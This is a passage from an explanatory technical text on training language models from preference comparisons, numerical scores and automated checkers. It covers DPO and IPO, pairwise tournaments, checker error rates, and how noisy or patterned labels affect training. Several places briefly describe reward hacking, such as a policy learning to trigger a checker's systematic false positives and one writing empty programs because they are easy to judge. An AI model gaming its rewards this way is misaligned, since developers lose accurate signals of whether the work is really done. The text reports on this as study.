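| 2 | Wrong | Right | Self-checking |
| 1 | Wrong | Wrong | Direct, because it is shorter |

The direct method wins eight comparisons to two without any rater making a mistake, although its accuracy is 70% and its rival's is 90%. If the policy can't identify in advance which problems need checking, and so must use one method for all of them, training on these labels will push it towards the direct one. A Bradley–Terry model that gives each method a single score would put the direct method ahead by log(8/2), or about 1.39.

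Numerical values would have prevented this. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a shorter answer is worth an extra 0.1, the direct method earns 7 + 10 × 0.1 = 8 points and the self-checking method earns 9. If the developer values brevity at 0.3 instead, the direct method earns 10 points and is the better choice. The two methods tie when brevity is worth 0.2. Raters would give the same ten labels at any value between 0 and 1, so nobody can tell from the labels alone which method the developer should want.

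Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that this difficulty is general. Two models might differ on only two prompts, with each model better on one of them. Two developers might agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their raters would produce the same comparisons, so any training algorithm would choose the same model for both developers, and one of them would get the wrong model. Collecting more comparisons would not help, because those would be identical too. In the paper's example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while the other has slightly better wording on two prompts, worth 0.2 each, and the model with better wording wins two comparisons to one.

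The proof assumes that the policy must do worse on some prompts to do better on others. A policy that could give the best available answer to every prompt would lose nothing by learning from comparisons. To see whether real training involves such trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out examples during a DPO run. The total loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of those increases may come from an ordinary failure to generalise rather than from improving on other examples.

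To fix this, the researchers asked raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Dollar amounts are proportional in a way that star ratings aren't, since a five-star answer isn't five times as good as a one-star answer. They collected these amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, and raters reported that it took only 6–10% longer than comparing alone. The payments were hypothetical, so the amounts may not match what people would really spend. The researchers then changed DPO so that the gap between the policy's implied scores had to match the stated amount, instead of only requiring the better answer to score higher.

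In the most direct test, raters also said which of two models they preferred overall, when the models differed on just three prompts. DPO favoured the model raters preferred in 83% of 401 cases, and the version with amounts did so in 90%. After a full training run on the collected data, both versions produced the raters' preferred answer only about 51% of the time, barely better than chance. The version with amounts did better than DPO when each pair counted in proportion to its amount (56.7% against 52.8%) and worse on pairs that differed in style (55.6% against 66.7%). The amounts seem to have changed which pairs the model got right rather than how many.

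### Skills as candidates in an election

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, explain why a policy would face such trade-offs and work out how large the resulting losses can be. They assume that a model acquires its skills, which they call circuits, before post-training, and that post-training only changes which skill the model uses for which question. This is a simplification, but some evidence supports it. Reinforcement learning on a single example and imitating worked solutions that contain errors can both improve a model noticeably, which suggests that post-training mostly brings out abilities the model already had.

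Because a model can't have a separate rule for every possible question, it sorts questions into a limited number of internal categories and applies the same skill, or the same random mixture of skills, to every question in a category. It may put two problems in the same category even though only one of them needs careful checking.

Zhao and colleagues compare this to an election in which the skills are the candidates and the questions are the voters. Each question ranks the skills by how well they would answer it. The internal categories are the districts, and post-training draws the districts and chooses a winner in each. Earlier work on voting and preference training treated the raters as the voters and attributed the problem to disagreement among them, but in this version the problem arises even if every rater agrees.

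Ordinary RLHF corresponds to a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. The rule can reject a good compromise. Suppose that a model must use one skill for three questions:

| Skill | Value on question 1 | Value on question 2 | Value on question 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
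| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |

Skill C is nearly as good as the best skill on every question but never the best, so the Borda count picks A.

A cleverer voting rule can't fully solve the problem. By the main theorem, for every pretrained model and every algorithm that learns only from comparisons, there is some goal on which the trained policy falls short of the best policy the same model could have become. The ratio between the two grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of skills. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons and fresh ones throughout training. The only condition is that possible questions greatly outnumber the model's skills and internal categories.

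The proof is easiest to follow for a model with 100 skills that can't distinguish between questions. Suppose the questions fall into ten equal groups, with skill 1 ranked highest in the first group, skill 2 in the second, and so on. The algorithm uses these rankings to assign a probability to each skill. At least one of the ten top-ranked skills, say skill 7, must then have a probability of 10% or less.

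Now suppose that the choice of skill matters much only for the questions in group 7. On those questions, skill 7 earns 1 and every other skill earns almost nothing, while on the other 90% of questions any skill earns about 0.01. The rankings are all unchanged. The policy earns at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019 per question. A policy that always used skill 7 would earn 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, nearly six times as much. With 10,000 skills and 100 groups, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 51. The algorithm couldn't have avoided this loss, because any skill it neglected could have been the one that mattered.

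The theorem describes a worst case. It guarantees that a bad goal exists for every model, but not that developers often have one, and in practice models trained against learned reward models have become better at maths. Zhao and colleagues argue that the problem is likely to appear in reasoning, and they cite backtracking, in which a model stops, reconsiders its last step and tries another route. They used a language model to examine the backtracking in DeepSeek-R1's answers to maths and logic problems, and found that the vast majority of it served no purpose. But a model can't easily detect beforehand when it has made a mistake, so backtracking is still useful. Like skill C and the self-checking method, it is a slight disadvantage on most questions but saves the answer on a few.

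They then tested whether raters would penalise backtracking. For each of 50 maths and reasoning questions, they sampled many answers and picked two correct ones, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of pairs. This held both with the instructions OpenAI had given to InstructGPT's labellers and with a short prompt asking which answer was better.

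The experiment reproduces the seven problems in the earlier example that both methods solve, but not the two that only self-checking solves, so it can't show which habit would win overall. Nobody trained a model on the results. Human raters might also penalize backtracking less than Gemini did, or might see only the final answer and so have no backtracking to penalize.

### Recovering the size of a difference

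One reply to these results is that real raters are inconsistent, and that their inconsistency contains the missing information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how far an answer leads can be calculated from its share of the votes. In the ten-problem example, with brevity worth 0.1, the direct answer leads by 0.1 on eight problems and trails by 0.9 on two. Raters who followed the model would choose it 52.5% of the time on the eight and 28.9% of the time on the two. The direct answer would therefore get 47.8% of all votes, and the more accurate method would win. Earlier theoretical work had shown that preference training can find the best policy when votes follow this pattern.

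The more accurate method leads only because the raters are unreliable. If they become more careful, so that every gap counts ten times as much, the direct answer wins 73% of the votes on the eight problems and almost none on the other two. Its total rises to 58.5%, which puts the less accurate method ahead again. In principle a developer could still recover the sizes of the gaps by examining each problem separately, but this would take an enormous number of votes, because at a gap of 9 only about one vote in 8,100 goes to the weaker answer.

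Most preference datasets have only one vote for each pair. Whitfill and Slocum add that the share of votes an answer gets may not reflect the importance of the improvement at all. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice. Both votes would be close to 100%, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equal.

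A developer would also need to know how votes relate to value. Zhao and colleagues consider raters who choose answer A with probability u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)), where u is an answer's value. This is also a Bradley–Terry model, but it uses the values directly instead of as exponents. Answers worth 1 and 0.5 on one question then produce a 67% vote for the better answer, and so do answers worth 0.01 and 0.005 on another. The votes depend only on the ratio between the two values, so they don't show that the first question matters a hundred times more than the second. Under this model, the worst shortfall grows with the number of skills rather than with its square root.

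The reply they find most promising is to collect a few numerical scores alongside the comparisons. A voting rule called Acceptable Range Voting keeps the shortfall within a fixed factor, however many options there are. The number of scores it needs grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the number of options, so going from 100 options to 10,000 only quadruples it. Raters could supply these scores by flagging especially bad answers or stating how strong a preference is. However, a shortfall within a fixed factor can still be a real loss, and the scores have to track what the developer values.

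Developers can also let raters declare a tie. If the raters in the ten-problem example ignored length and tied any two answers that were equally correct, there would be eight ties and two wins for self-checking. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) trains on such labels with an extended Bradley–Terry model. In the standard form of that extension, the chance that A wins outright is

e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + θ e^(r(B)))

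and the probability left over, after each answer's chance of winning, goes to a tie. If θ is 2 and the scores are equal, a win for A, a win for B and a tie each have a probability of one third. Zhao and colleagues recommend ties only for goals close to pass or fail. With a poem or a travel plan there are many degrees of success, and raters who tie everything except large differences throw away most of what they noticed.

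A developer who already knows that backtracking is useful can tell raters not to penalise it. But reinforcement learning is attractive partly because it can produce useful habits nobody thought to ask for.

### Pairs that always go the same way

Raters who always choose the right answer over the wrong one also make it harder to fit scores. The Bradley–Terry loss for such a pair is about 0.007 when the right answer's score leads by 5 and 0.00005 when it leads by 10. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so no finite gap is the best fit. In theory, training should push the two scores apart forever.

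In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) analysed how DPO handles unanimous preferences. The KL penalty restrains the policy by dividing each score gap by β, but when every label favours the same answer, the gap is infinite and stays infinite after the division. The preferred answer ends up with all the probability, however strong the penalty. A pair with a single label has the same effect, because that label makes the preference unanimous. Readers might split 60/40 over two poems, but if the dataset contains only one reader's choice between them, the DPO loss treats that choice as certain.

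This problem is milder in ordinary preference RL than in DPO. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes the difference to the separate reward model, which limits the problem and which DPO removes. A reward model has to fit scores to many overlapping pairs at once, and developers usually stop training it long before any gap between scores becomes extreme.

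The alternative that Azar and colleagues proposed is called IPO, or identity preference optimization. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains, DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of winning, log(q / (1 − q)), where q is the probability that an answer wins. The log-odds are 4.6 when q is 0.99, 6.9 when q is 0.999 and infinite when q is 1. IPO maximises q itself, which can't exceed 1. Its loss, with the same symbols as for DPO, is

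IPO loss = ( β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)] − ½ )²

This loss is lowest at a specific gap between the two answers, so the penalty works again. If the answers start out equally likely, the target odds are e⁵, or about 148 to 1, when β is 0.1, and about 1.6 to 1 when β is 1. In a small synthetic experiment, DPO overfitted to its labels and IPO did not.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss controls the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers but not the probability of either one, so both can drift far from their starting values while the ratio stays on target. IPO also treats every win as the same size. It stops the policy from overreacting to a corrected spelling mistake, but it gives no extra weight to corrected medical advice.

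### The noise in numerical scores

The case for asking for scores instead of comparisons depends on people's scores being as reliable as their comparisons. If they are, two scores contain everything a comparison does and more, since anyone who has them can work out which answer is better.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, tested that assumption with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, using 100 workers for each task. Some workers gave a number for each item, such as the age of a person in a photograph, and others saw two items and chose the one with the higher value. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two neighbouring items had the higher number.

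| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Time to compare | Time to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
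| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks have no known answers, so their error rates measure how often workers disagreed with each other. Comparing was less noisy in six of the seven tasks and faster in all of them. Scoring was less noisy only for the taglines, the task most like choosing between poems, and the two-point difference is too small to show that scoring works better for matters of taste. People apparently don't compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. Comparing also removes the differences between generous and harsh raters, since a rater who adds 10 points to every score still ranks the items in the same order.

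Lower noise has to make up for the detail that each comparison lacks. Shah and colleagues worked out when it does, assuming bell-shaped noise and an equal number of judgements for every item or pair. With n judgements of d items, the squared error from scores is σ_c² × d/n, where σ_c is the typical noise in a score. The error from comparisons lies between b₁σ² × d/n and b₂σ² × d/n, where σ is the noise in a comparison and b₁ and b₂ depend on how widely quality varies relative to that noise. Since d/n appears in every expression, it cancels:

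- Comparisons are better if b₂σ² is less than σ_c².
- Scores are better if b₁σ² is greater than σ_c².

Between these limits, the theory doesn't determine which method is better. The choice doesn't depend on how many items there are or how many judgements the developer can collect. An earlier version of the work, Shah, Parekh and colleagues' *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), recommends trying both methods on a few questions with known answers before collecting data, measuring the noise in each, and using comparisons if their noise is low enough.

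The 2015 paper also estimated the true values in three of the tasks, using answers from five workers at a time. For city distances, using comparisons instead of scores roughly halved the squared error, from 0.330 to 0.168. For piano notes, it reduced the error from 0.508 to 0.444. For spelling mistakes, where the two methods had been almost equally noisy, scores gave a slightly lower error (0.350 against 0.358).

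These results don't contradict Zhao and colleagues. Shah's team assumed that raters disagree more about close pairs than distant ones, which is the kind of pattern that makes it possible to estimate the size of a difference from votes. They also assumed a limit on how far apart the items can be. Without one, the possible error in scores estimated from comparisons is infinite, for the same reason that no gap best fits a unanimous vote. Comparisons therefore work best on items close enough for people to disagree about, which excludes a right answer paired with an obviously wrong one.

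### Picking the correct answer from a crowd

Language models have similar trouble with scores. In *V1* (2026), Singh, Li and colleagues asked models to write 16 solutions to a problem and then choose the best one without running any tests. In one version, the model scored each solution separately from 1 to 10. In the other, it saw two solutions side by side and scored both.

When the model scored answers separately, the scores often clustered near the top of the scale. On one programming problem, it gave full marks to 12 of its 16 programs and selected one that was too slow to pass, although four of the 16 were correct. When it compared the programs in pairs, its comparisons identified the difference between the algorithms, and it selected a fast program that worked. On another problem, only one program was correct. The model gave it 8 and a wrong program 10, but ranked the correct one first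 in pairwise comparisons.

Comparing every pair of the 16 solutions would take 120 comparisons, so the researchers ran a tournament of up to 48. The tournament first compared each solution with a few others, then paired solutions with similar records, because those results are the hardest to predict. A wide win counted for more than a narrow one, so the method kept some information about how much better one solution was, which a bare preference leaves out.

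On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, pairwise checking raised the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-20B from 66.1% to 73.3%. On a Harvard–MIT mathematics competition, the gain was 10 points. The largest tournaments of paired comparisons use three times as many checks as separate scoring, but the advantage remained when each method had 64 calls to a smaller model. With that budget, the smaller model averaged about 45% on code problems with pairs and 33% with separate scores. On 300 real software bugs, Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed 33.3% when it compared its patches in pairs, 28.3% when it scored them separately, and 26.3% when it submitted its first patch.

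Singh and colleagues also trained a model to write programs and compare them at the same time, with test results as the reward for both. They used only pairs with at least one correct program, because pairs of two wrong programs had given the model a reason to write empty ones, which are very easy to judge. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, the model reached 53.9%, compared with 47.4% for one trained to score programs separately.

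*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) tests knockout tournaments between eight candidate answers. In most of the tests, five judges voted on each match, each considering one aspect, such as logic or factual accuracy. The judges saw the two answers in both orders and could declare no preference. In one task, the answer had to be a legal square for the last move of an unfinished chess game. When GPT-5.2 wrote the answers and the smaller GPT-5-mini judged them, the majority chose the correct answer over an incorrect one 87.9% of the time. Across four tasks with right answers and two pairs of models, the figure ranged from 78.4% to 92.3%.

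In a knockout among eight answers, a single correct answer has to win three matches to be chosen. If the matches were independent, it would win all three about 68% of the time when each comparison is 87.9% accurate, and 48% of the time at 78.4%. A random pick would be correct 12.5% of the time.

But comparison alone didn't produce these gains. When Guan and Du replaced the five specialised judges with five votes on the plain question "which solution is better?", GPT-5.2's accuracy on AIME problems fell from 82.7% to 69.3%. Judges that assessed the same aspects as the specialised ones, but approved or rejected each answer separately, reached 78.0%. The plain comparison also did worse than separate approval in eight of the other nine combinations of task and model. So what a judge is asked to assess can matter more than whether it sees one answer or two.

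Comparisons only show which answer the judges prefer, so a tournament produces a winner even when every candidate is wrong. With 16 answers per problem, GPT-5.2 had no correct candidate on 57% of the Harvard–MIT problems, while the judges passed over a correct answer on only 1.1%. With a reliable score for each answer, the developer could have identified the groups with no correct answer and either sampled again or left those questions unanswered.

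## Wrong labels from checkers, reward models and judges

Unlike a tournament, a checker judges each answer separately, so it can reject a whole group of wrong answers if its verdicts are right. But checkers make mistakes, as do the reward models and judges that developers use where no good checker exists. Even many random mistakes do little harm, while a smaller number that follow a pattern can do a lot.

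### How much signal errors leave

A false positive is a wrong answer that a checker rewards, and a false negative is a right answer that it does not reward. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it rewards, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that it does not.

Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, at random. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. With a perfect checker the gap between them would be 1, but here it is 0.7. In general the gap is

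J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 0 for a checker that flips a coin, accepts everything or rejects everything, and negative for one that accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones.

The policy learns only from the gap J between the rates at which the checker accepts right and wrong answers, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes whatever right and wrong answers earn alike. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage is J/s higher for right answers than for wrong ones, where s is the standard deviation of the rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) finds the same factor. If the policy is right 25% of the time, a perfect checker produces a difference of 1/0.433 = 2.31. The checker above accepts 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75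 = 27.5% of answers, so s is 0.447 and the difference is 0.7/0.447 = 1.57. This is 68% of the difference with a perfect checker, close to J.

Comparisons lose signal in the same way. Suppose that a share q of careful raters would choose answer A, but a share e of the labels come out reversed at random. The recorded share of votes for A is q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e, which rearranges to

recorded share − ½ = (1 − 2e) × (q − ½)

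If 90% of careful raters would choose A and 20% of labels are reversed at random, A gets 74% of the votes. Its lead over an even split shrinks from 40 points to 24. In general, reversing a fraction e of the labels multiplies that lead by 1 − 2e, which equals J when both error rates are e. The same answer still leads as long as e is below a half, but the developer needs more labels to identify it. When raters are almost evenly split, it takes about 2.8 times as many labels if e is 0.2, and 25 times as many if e is 0.4.

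### An audit of 750 answers

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error on hard-to-verify maths. Half of their 250 problems had answer formats that tend to confuse checkers, and a small model almost never solved the other half. Three models answered each problem. The last column below is derived from the published rates.

| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
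|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule | 10.1% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
| Math-Verify, used directly | 38.6% | 1.6% | 0.37 |
| Math-Verify, as set up in the training library verl | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
| Language model trained to check answers | 49.5% | 6.3% | 0.43 |
| Maths reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 |
| Maths reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 0.51 |
| Maths reward model, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 0.50 |
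| Maths reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 |

The strictest rule has high precision, since 97.5% of the answers it accepts are right. But the figures imply that it accepted only about 39 of some 387 right answers, and one wrong one. At a threshold of 3, the reward model accepted about 326 right answers and 122 wrong ones. A policy trained on those verdicts would often be rewarded for a mistake, yet J at this threshold is five times higher than for the strictest rule.

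The best rule still beats everything else in the table. It uses the same software, Math-Verify, as the rule with a J of 0.37, so the set-up alone nearly doubled J. When used directly, Math-Verify can reject a right answer because the answer is a list and the reference is a set.

This audit shows rule-based checkers at close to their worst, because many of the problems were chosen for their awkward answer formats. The reward model's figures are also only a rough guide to training. GRPO normally uses the reward model's raw scores rather than a threshold, so two wrong answers that both pass the threshold can receive very different rewards.

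### Which way the errors go

The same pattern appears on more ordinary problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors. In one, Huang and colleagues found that at least 99% of the maths answers that rules accept are right, but that the rules accept 86–93% of right answers on average. On general science questions, they accept only 35–58% of right answers. Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers that a rule had rejected were correct, usually in a different language, format or notation from the reference.

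Learned checkers more often err by accepting wrong answers. Cai, Wang and Liu tested a rule and a language model as checkers on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. The rule had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, for a J of about 0.90. The language model had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives, for a J of about 0.50.

Whether a checker accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones depends on what it tests, though, and not just on whether it is a rule or a model. Unit tests are rules, but they accept wrong programs when they try too few inputs. When Liu, Xia and colleagues gave HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests, models' scores fell by up to 19–29%. Adding tests can also cause correct programs to be rejected. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of the tests that language models had written to repair weak test suites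 were defective and rejected the official solution. Even a proof checker such as Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, which may not match the intended problem.

A checker also gives wrong labels when the reference answer is wrong, even if it compares answers perfectly. It rejects right answers and accepts the wrong answer that matches the reference. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for turning plain-language questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 of them.

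Reward models can be overly strict too. El Mansouri and colleagues tested AceMath-7B-RM, the reward model that Tao and colleagues audited. It accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers in their test were artificially corrupted solutions, which may have been easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

Error rates therefore depend on which model writes the answers, and that model changes during training. Gupta and Joshi report that a checker without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. A value of J measured before training may no longer apply by the end.

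### Random errors in training

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. It is systematic if its probability also depends on something else about the question or the answer, as when a rule rejects every answer written as a fraction. A policy can't learn to avoid or cause random errors, but it can learn to trigger some systematic false positives. This leads to reward hacking, which can do far more damage than you would expect from the error rates.

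For random errors, Rad and colleagues describe how the probability p of a wrong answer changes during training:

rate of change of p = −η × (J/s) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. If J is positive, p falls towards zero, and noise only slows the fall. The title of their paper refers to this prediction that noise changes the rate of learning but not its fate. If J is zero, training makes no progress, and if J is negative, p rises towards one.

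They tested it on about 10,000 Python problems with a 3-billion-parameter model from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. Unit tests served as a nearly perfect checker, and they then reversed its verdicts at chosen rates. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the model solved 12.8% of the test problems before training.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
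|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results change direction around J = 0, as predicted. At a J of 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives, and the formula for GRPO may explain why. When the policy solves only 12.8% of problems and the checker makes only false negatives, 4% of answers earn a reward. The standard deviation of the rewards, s, is then small, so J/s is 1.56. With only false positives, 74% of answers earn a reward and J/s is 0.68. In groups of eight, which Rad and colleagues used, the difference shrinks to about 25%, because most groups contain no rewarded answer when false negatives are so common.

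By the same formula, false negatives should do more harm than false positives once the policy solves more than half of the problems. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained smaller Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and found that false negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives did. Differences in how hard the problems are for the policy may explain this apparent contradiction.

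The same experiments cast doubt on the claim that noise affects only the speed of learning. Sampling more answers per question brought sharply diminishing returns and didn't close the gap with training on clean rewards. Rad and colleagues' own runs lasted 1,410 steps, too few to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

The prediction also assumes that training has no penalty for drifting from the starting policy. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with such a penalty, random errors lower the accuracy at which the policy settles, however long it trains. The size of the drop depends on β, the strength of the penalty. For a question that the starting policy gets right 25% of the time, their formula predicts that with β at 1, accuracy settles at about 81% with a perfect checker and 48% with one that rejects a quarter of right answers and accepts a quarter of wrong ones. With β at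 0.1, accuracy settles above 99% with either checker. In their experiments, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi note, however, that the training lacked GRPO's usual cap on updates, and that restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

### Reversing the reward on whole questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence that noise does little harm, in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths and, for randomly chosen questions, reversed the reward of every answer. With 40% of questions reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards. With 50% reversed, training failed.

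On a reversed question J is −1, and the policy learns to avoid the right answer. Across all questions the average J is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. The policy saw at most a third of the 57,000 questions before its accuracy levelled off, so it can't have improved by seeing the same question again with the correct reward. It must have learned something from the correctly rewarded questions that helped it answer others.

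Meta's Llama-3.1-8B could not do this. Its accuracy fell to 0 when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although the average J was still 0.4. It also did much worse than Qwen when rewards were clean, and Lv and colleagues attribute its fragility to weak reasoning before training.

How the errors are grouped also matters. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments on code in which Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found that reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing up to 15% of whole groups lowered them by less than 2. Lv and colleagues, by contrast, expected that reversing the rewards of individual answers, rather than whole questions, would only slow training.

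### Wrong answers the model already gives

Zhu and Kang studied wrong labels that follow a pattern. They began with a set of maths problems that other researchers had labelled with a Qwen model's wrong answers. Training on these labels had reportedly given results within 5% of those from training on correct ones. But when Zhu and Kang read 20 of the "wrong" labels, eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had marked equal expressions as different. They used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer, compared the labels with those lists, and checked samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

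Training on these labels gave accuracy 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 and 10.0 points lower on AIME than training on correct labels. Averaged over five tests, the drop in accuracy grew steadily from 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong to 9.8 points when all were. Given several attempts at each problem, the model trained entirely on wrong labels solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

These labels are especially harmful because they match mistakes the policy already tends to make. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a label affects training only if the policy sometimes writes an answer that matches it. Suppose the policy gives the right answer 30% of the time, one popular mistake 40% of the time, and other mistakes 30% of the time. If the reference answer is that popular mistake, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts 40/70,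 or 57%, of wrong ones, so J is −0.57. If the reference is a number that the policy never writes, every answer gets a reward of 0 and the question has no effect on training. In Zhu and Kang's runs, the policy's rewards were about two and a half times as high on the wrong labels as on the correct ones, presumably because it already favoured those answers.

Labels that the policy rarely matches can still lower its accuracy. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as labels, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. GRPO's scaling may contribute, because it gives a single chance match in a group of 16 an advantage of √15, or about 3.9.

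Natural errors in the database questions had similar effects. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters were trained on either the original 600 questions or the corrected versions. Accuracy on a separately corrected test was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the originals.

Judges also make patterned errors, which may be why a fairly accurate judge can be worse than none. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy perform worse than it did at the start, and judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. On an even mix of right and wrong answers, 81% accuracy means a J of 0.62, and the policy should have learned at that level if the errors had been random.

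Some systematic errors are mild. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained on programming problems whose tests passed some wrong programs. The policy earned 8.37 points more reward than sound tests would have given it, but its accuracy on new problems hardly changed. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps, so the policy had apparently not learned to exploit the faulty tests.

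### Why noise can look both harmless and destructive

Lv and colleagues reversed rewards at random, so the errors on different questions had no common direction and partly cancelled out. In Zhu and Kang's data, the wrong labels reinforced habits the model already had. The two results also look further apart than they are because Lv and colleagues emphasised how much their model had improved from 5%, while Zhu and Kang emphasised how far theirs fell short of a model trained on clean data.

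Much of that improvement needed no correct labels. Lv and colleagues also trained a policy by rewarding it for using stock phrases such as "first I need to", without checking its answers, and it briefly reached 70.2%. Clean rewards peaked 5.6 points higher. Reversing 40% of the rewards lowered the score by 3.8 points, or about two thirds of the gain that depended on checking answers. Similarly, Zhu and Kang's policy did about as well with entirely wrong labels as with a reward for putting its final answer in a box. So a policy trained on noisy labels can keep most of the total improvement but lose much of what correct labels add.

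Both sets of maths results come from Qwen models, as does most of this evidence. Gupta and Joshi's review includes 46 studies that train a policy, and 44 of them use a Qwen model. Llama's collapse suggests that other model families may tolerate less noise.

### Noise in comparisons

Developers can estimate how often raters are wrong from how often they disagree, but only if there is a right answer. If two raters choose between two answers and each is independently wrong with probability e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². If each answer is also equally likely to be the better one, Cohen's kappa is (1 − 2e)². The kappas of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2 would then imply that raters are wrong 24% and 19% of the time.

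Those figures aren't real error rates, because raters in those datasets mostly disagreed for other reasons. A 56% vote for the rhyming goldfish poem could come from readers who are split 56/44, or from readers who are split 60/40 with a fifth of the labels reversed by accident. On factual questions, the estimate can instead be too low, because raters who share a misconception agree on the wrong answer.

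Lv and colleagues tested how accurate a reward model needs to be on open-ended requests. They trained one on 38,500 pairs from HelpSteer3, a collection of conversations with human ratings, and saved versions that agreed with raters' choices on 65%, 75% and 85% of held-out pairs. They then used each version to train a separate Qwen policy. GPT-4o compared the policies' answers to 200 requests, and three graduate students broadly confirmed its verdicts. The policy trained with the 85% version won only 4 percentage points more comparisons than it lost against the 75% policy, but 25 points more against the 65% policy.

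This resembles the result in maths, where moderate noise did little harm and heavy noise did a lot. But the weaker reward models had less training, not reversed labels, and their scores were closer together, which also weakens the signal. Lv and colleagues could not separate the two effects. The accuracy figures also have a ceiling. If a fifth of the raters' labels are reversed at random, a reward model that always identifies the better answer will agree with only 80% of them.

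Comparing "40% noise" in maths with "25% noise" in a reward model therefore cannot show which method is more robust. The first figure is the share of questions whose rewards the researchers reversed, and the second is the share of pairs on which the model disagrees with people. Points on a maths test and wins awarded by a judge also have no common scale. Open-ended requests have no clean reward as a baseline either, so nobody can measure how much the noise reduced accuracy.

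A checker's random errors tend to average out because they fall on different answers each time the policy tries a question, but a reversed label in a fixed set of pairs stays reversed each time training reuses it. DPO is especially vulnerable to reversed labels because it treats a single label as certain, while a reward model can partly offset a bad label by learning from similar pairs.

### Correcting for errors

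If a developer knows both error rates, a simple formula restores the average reward:

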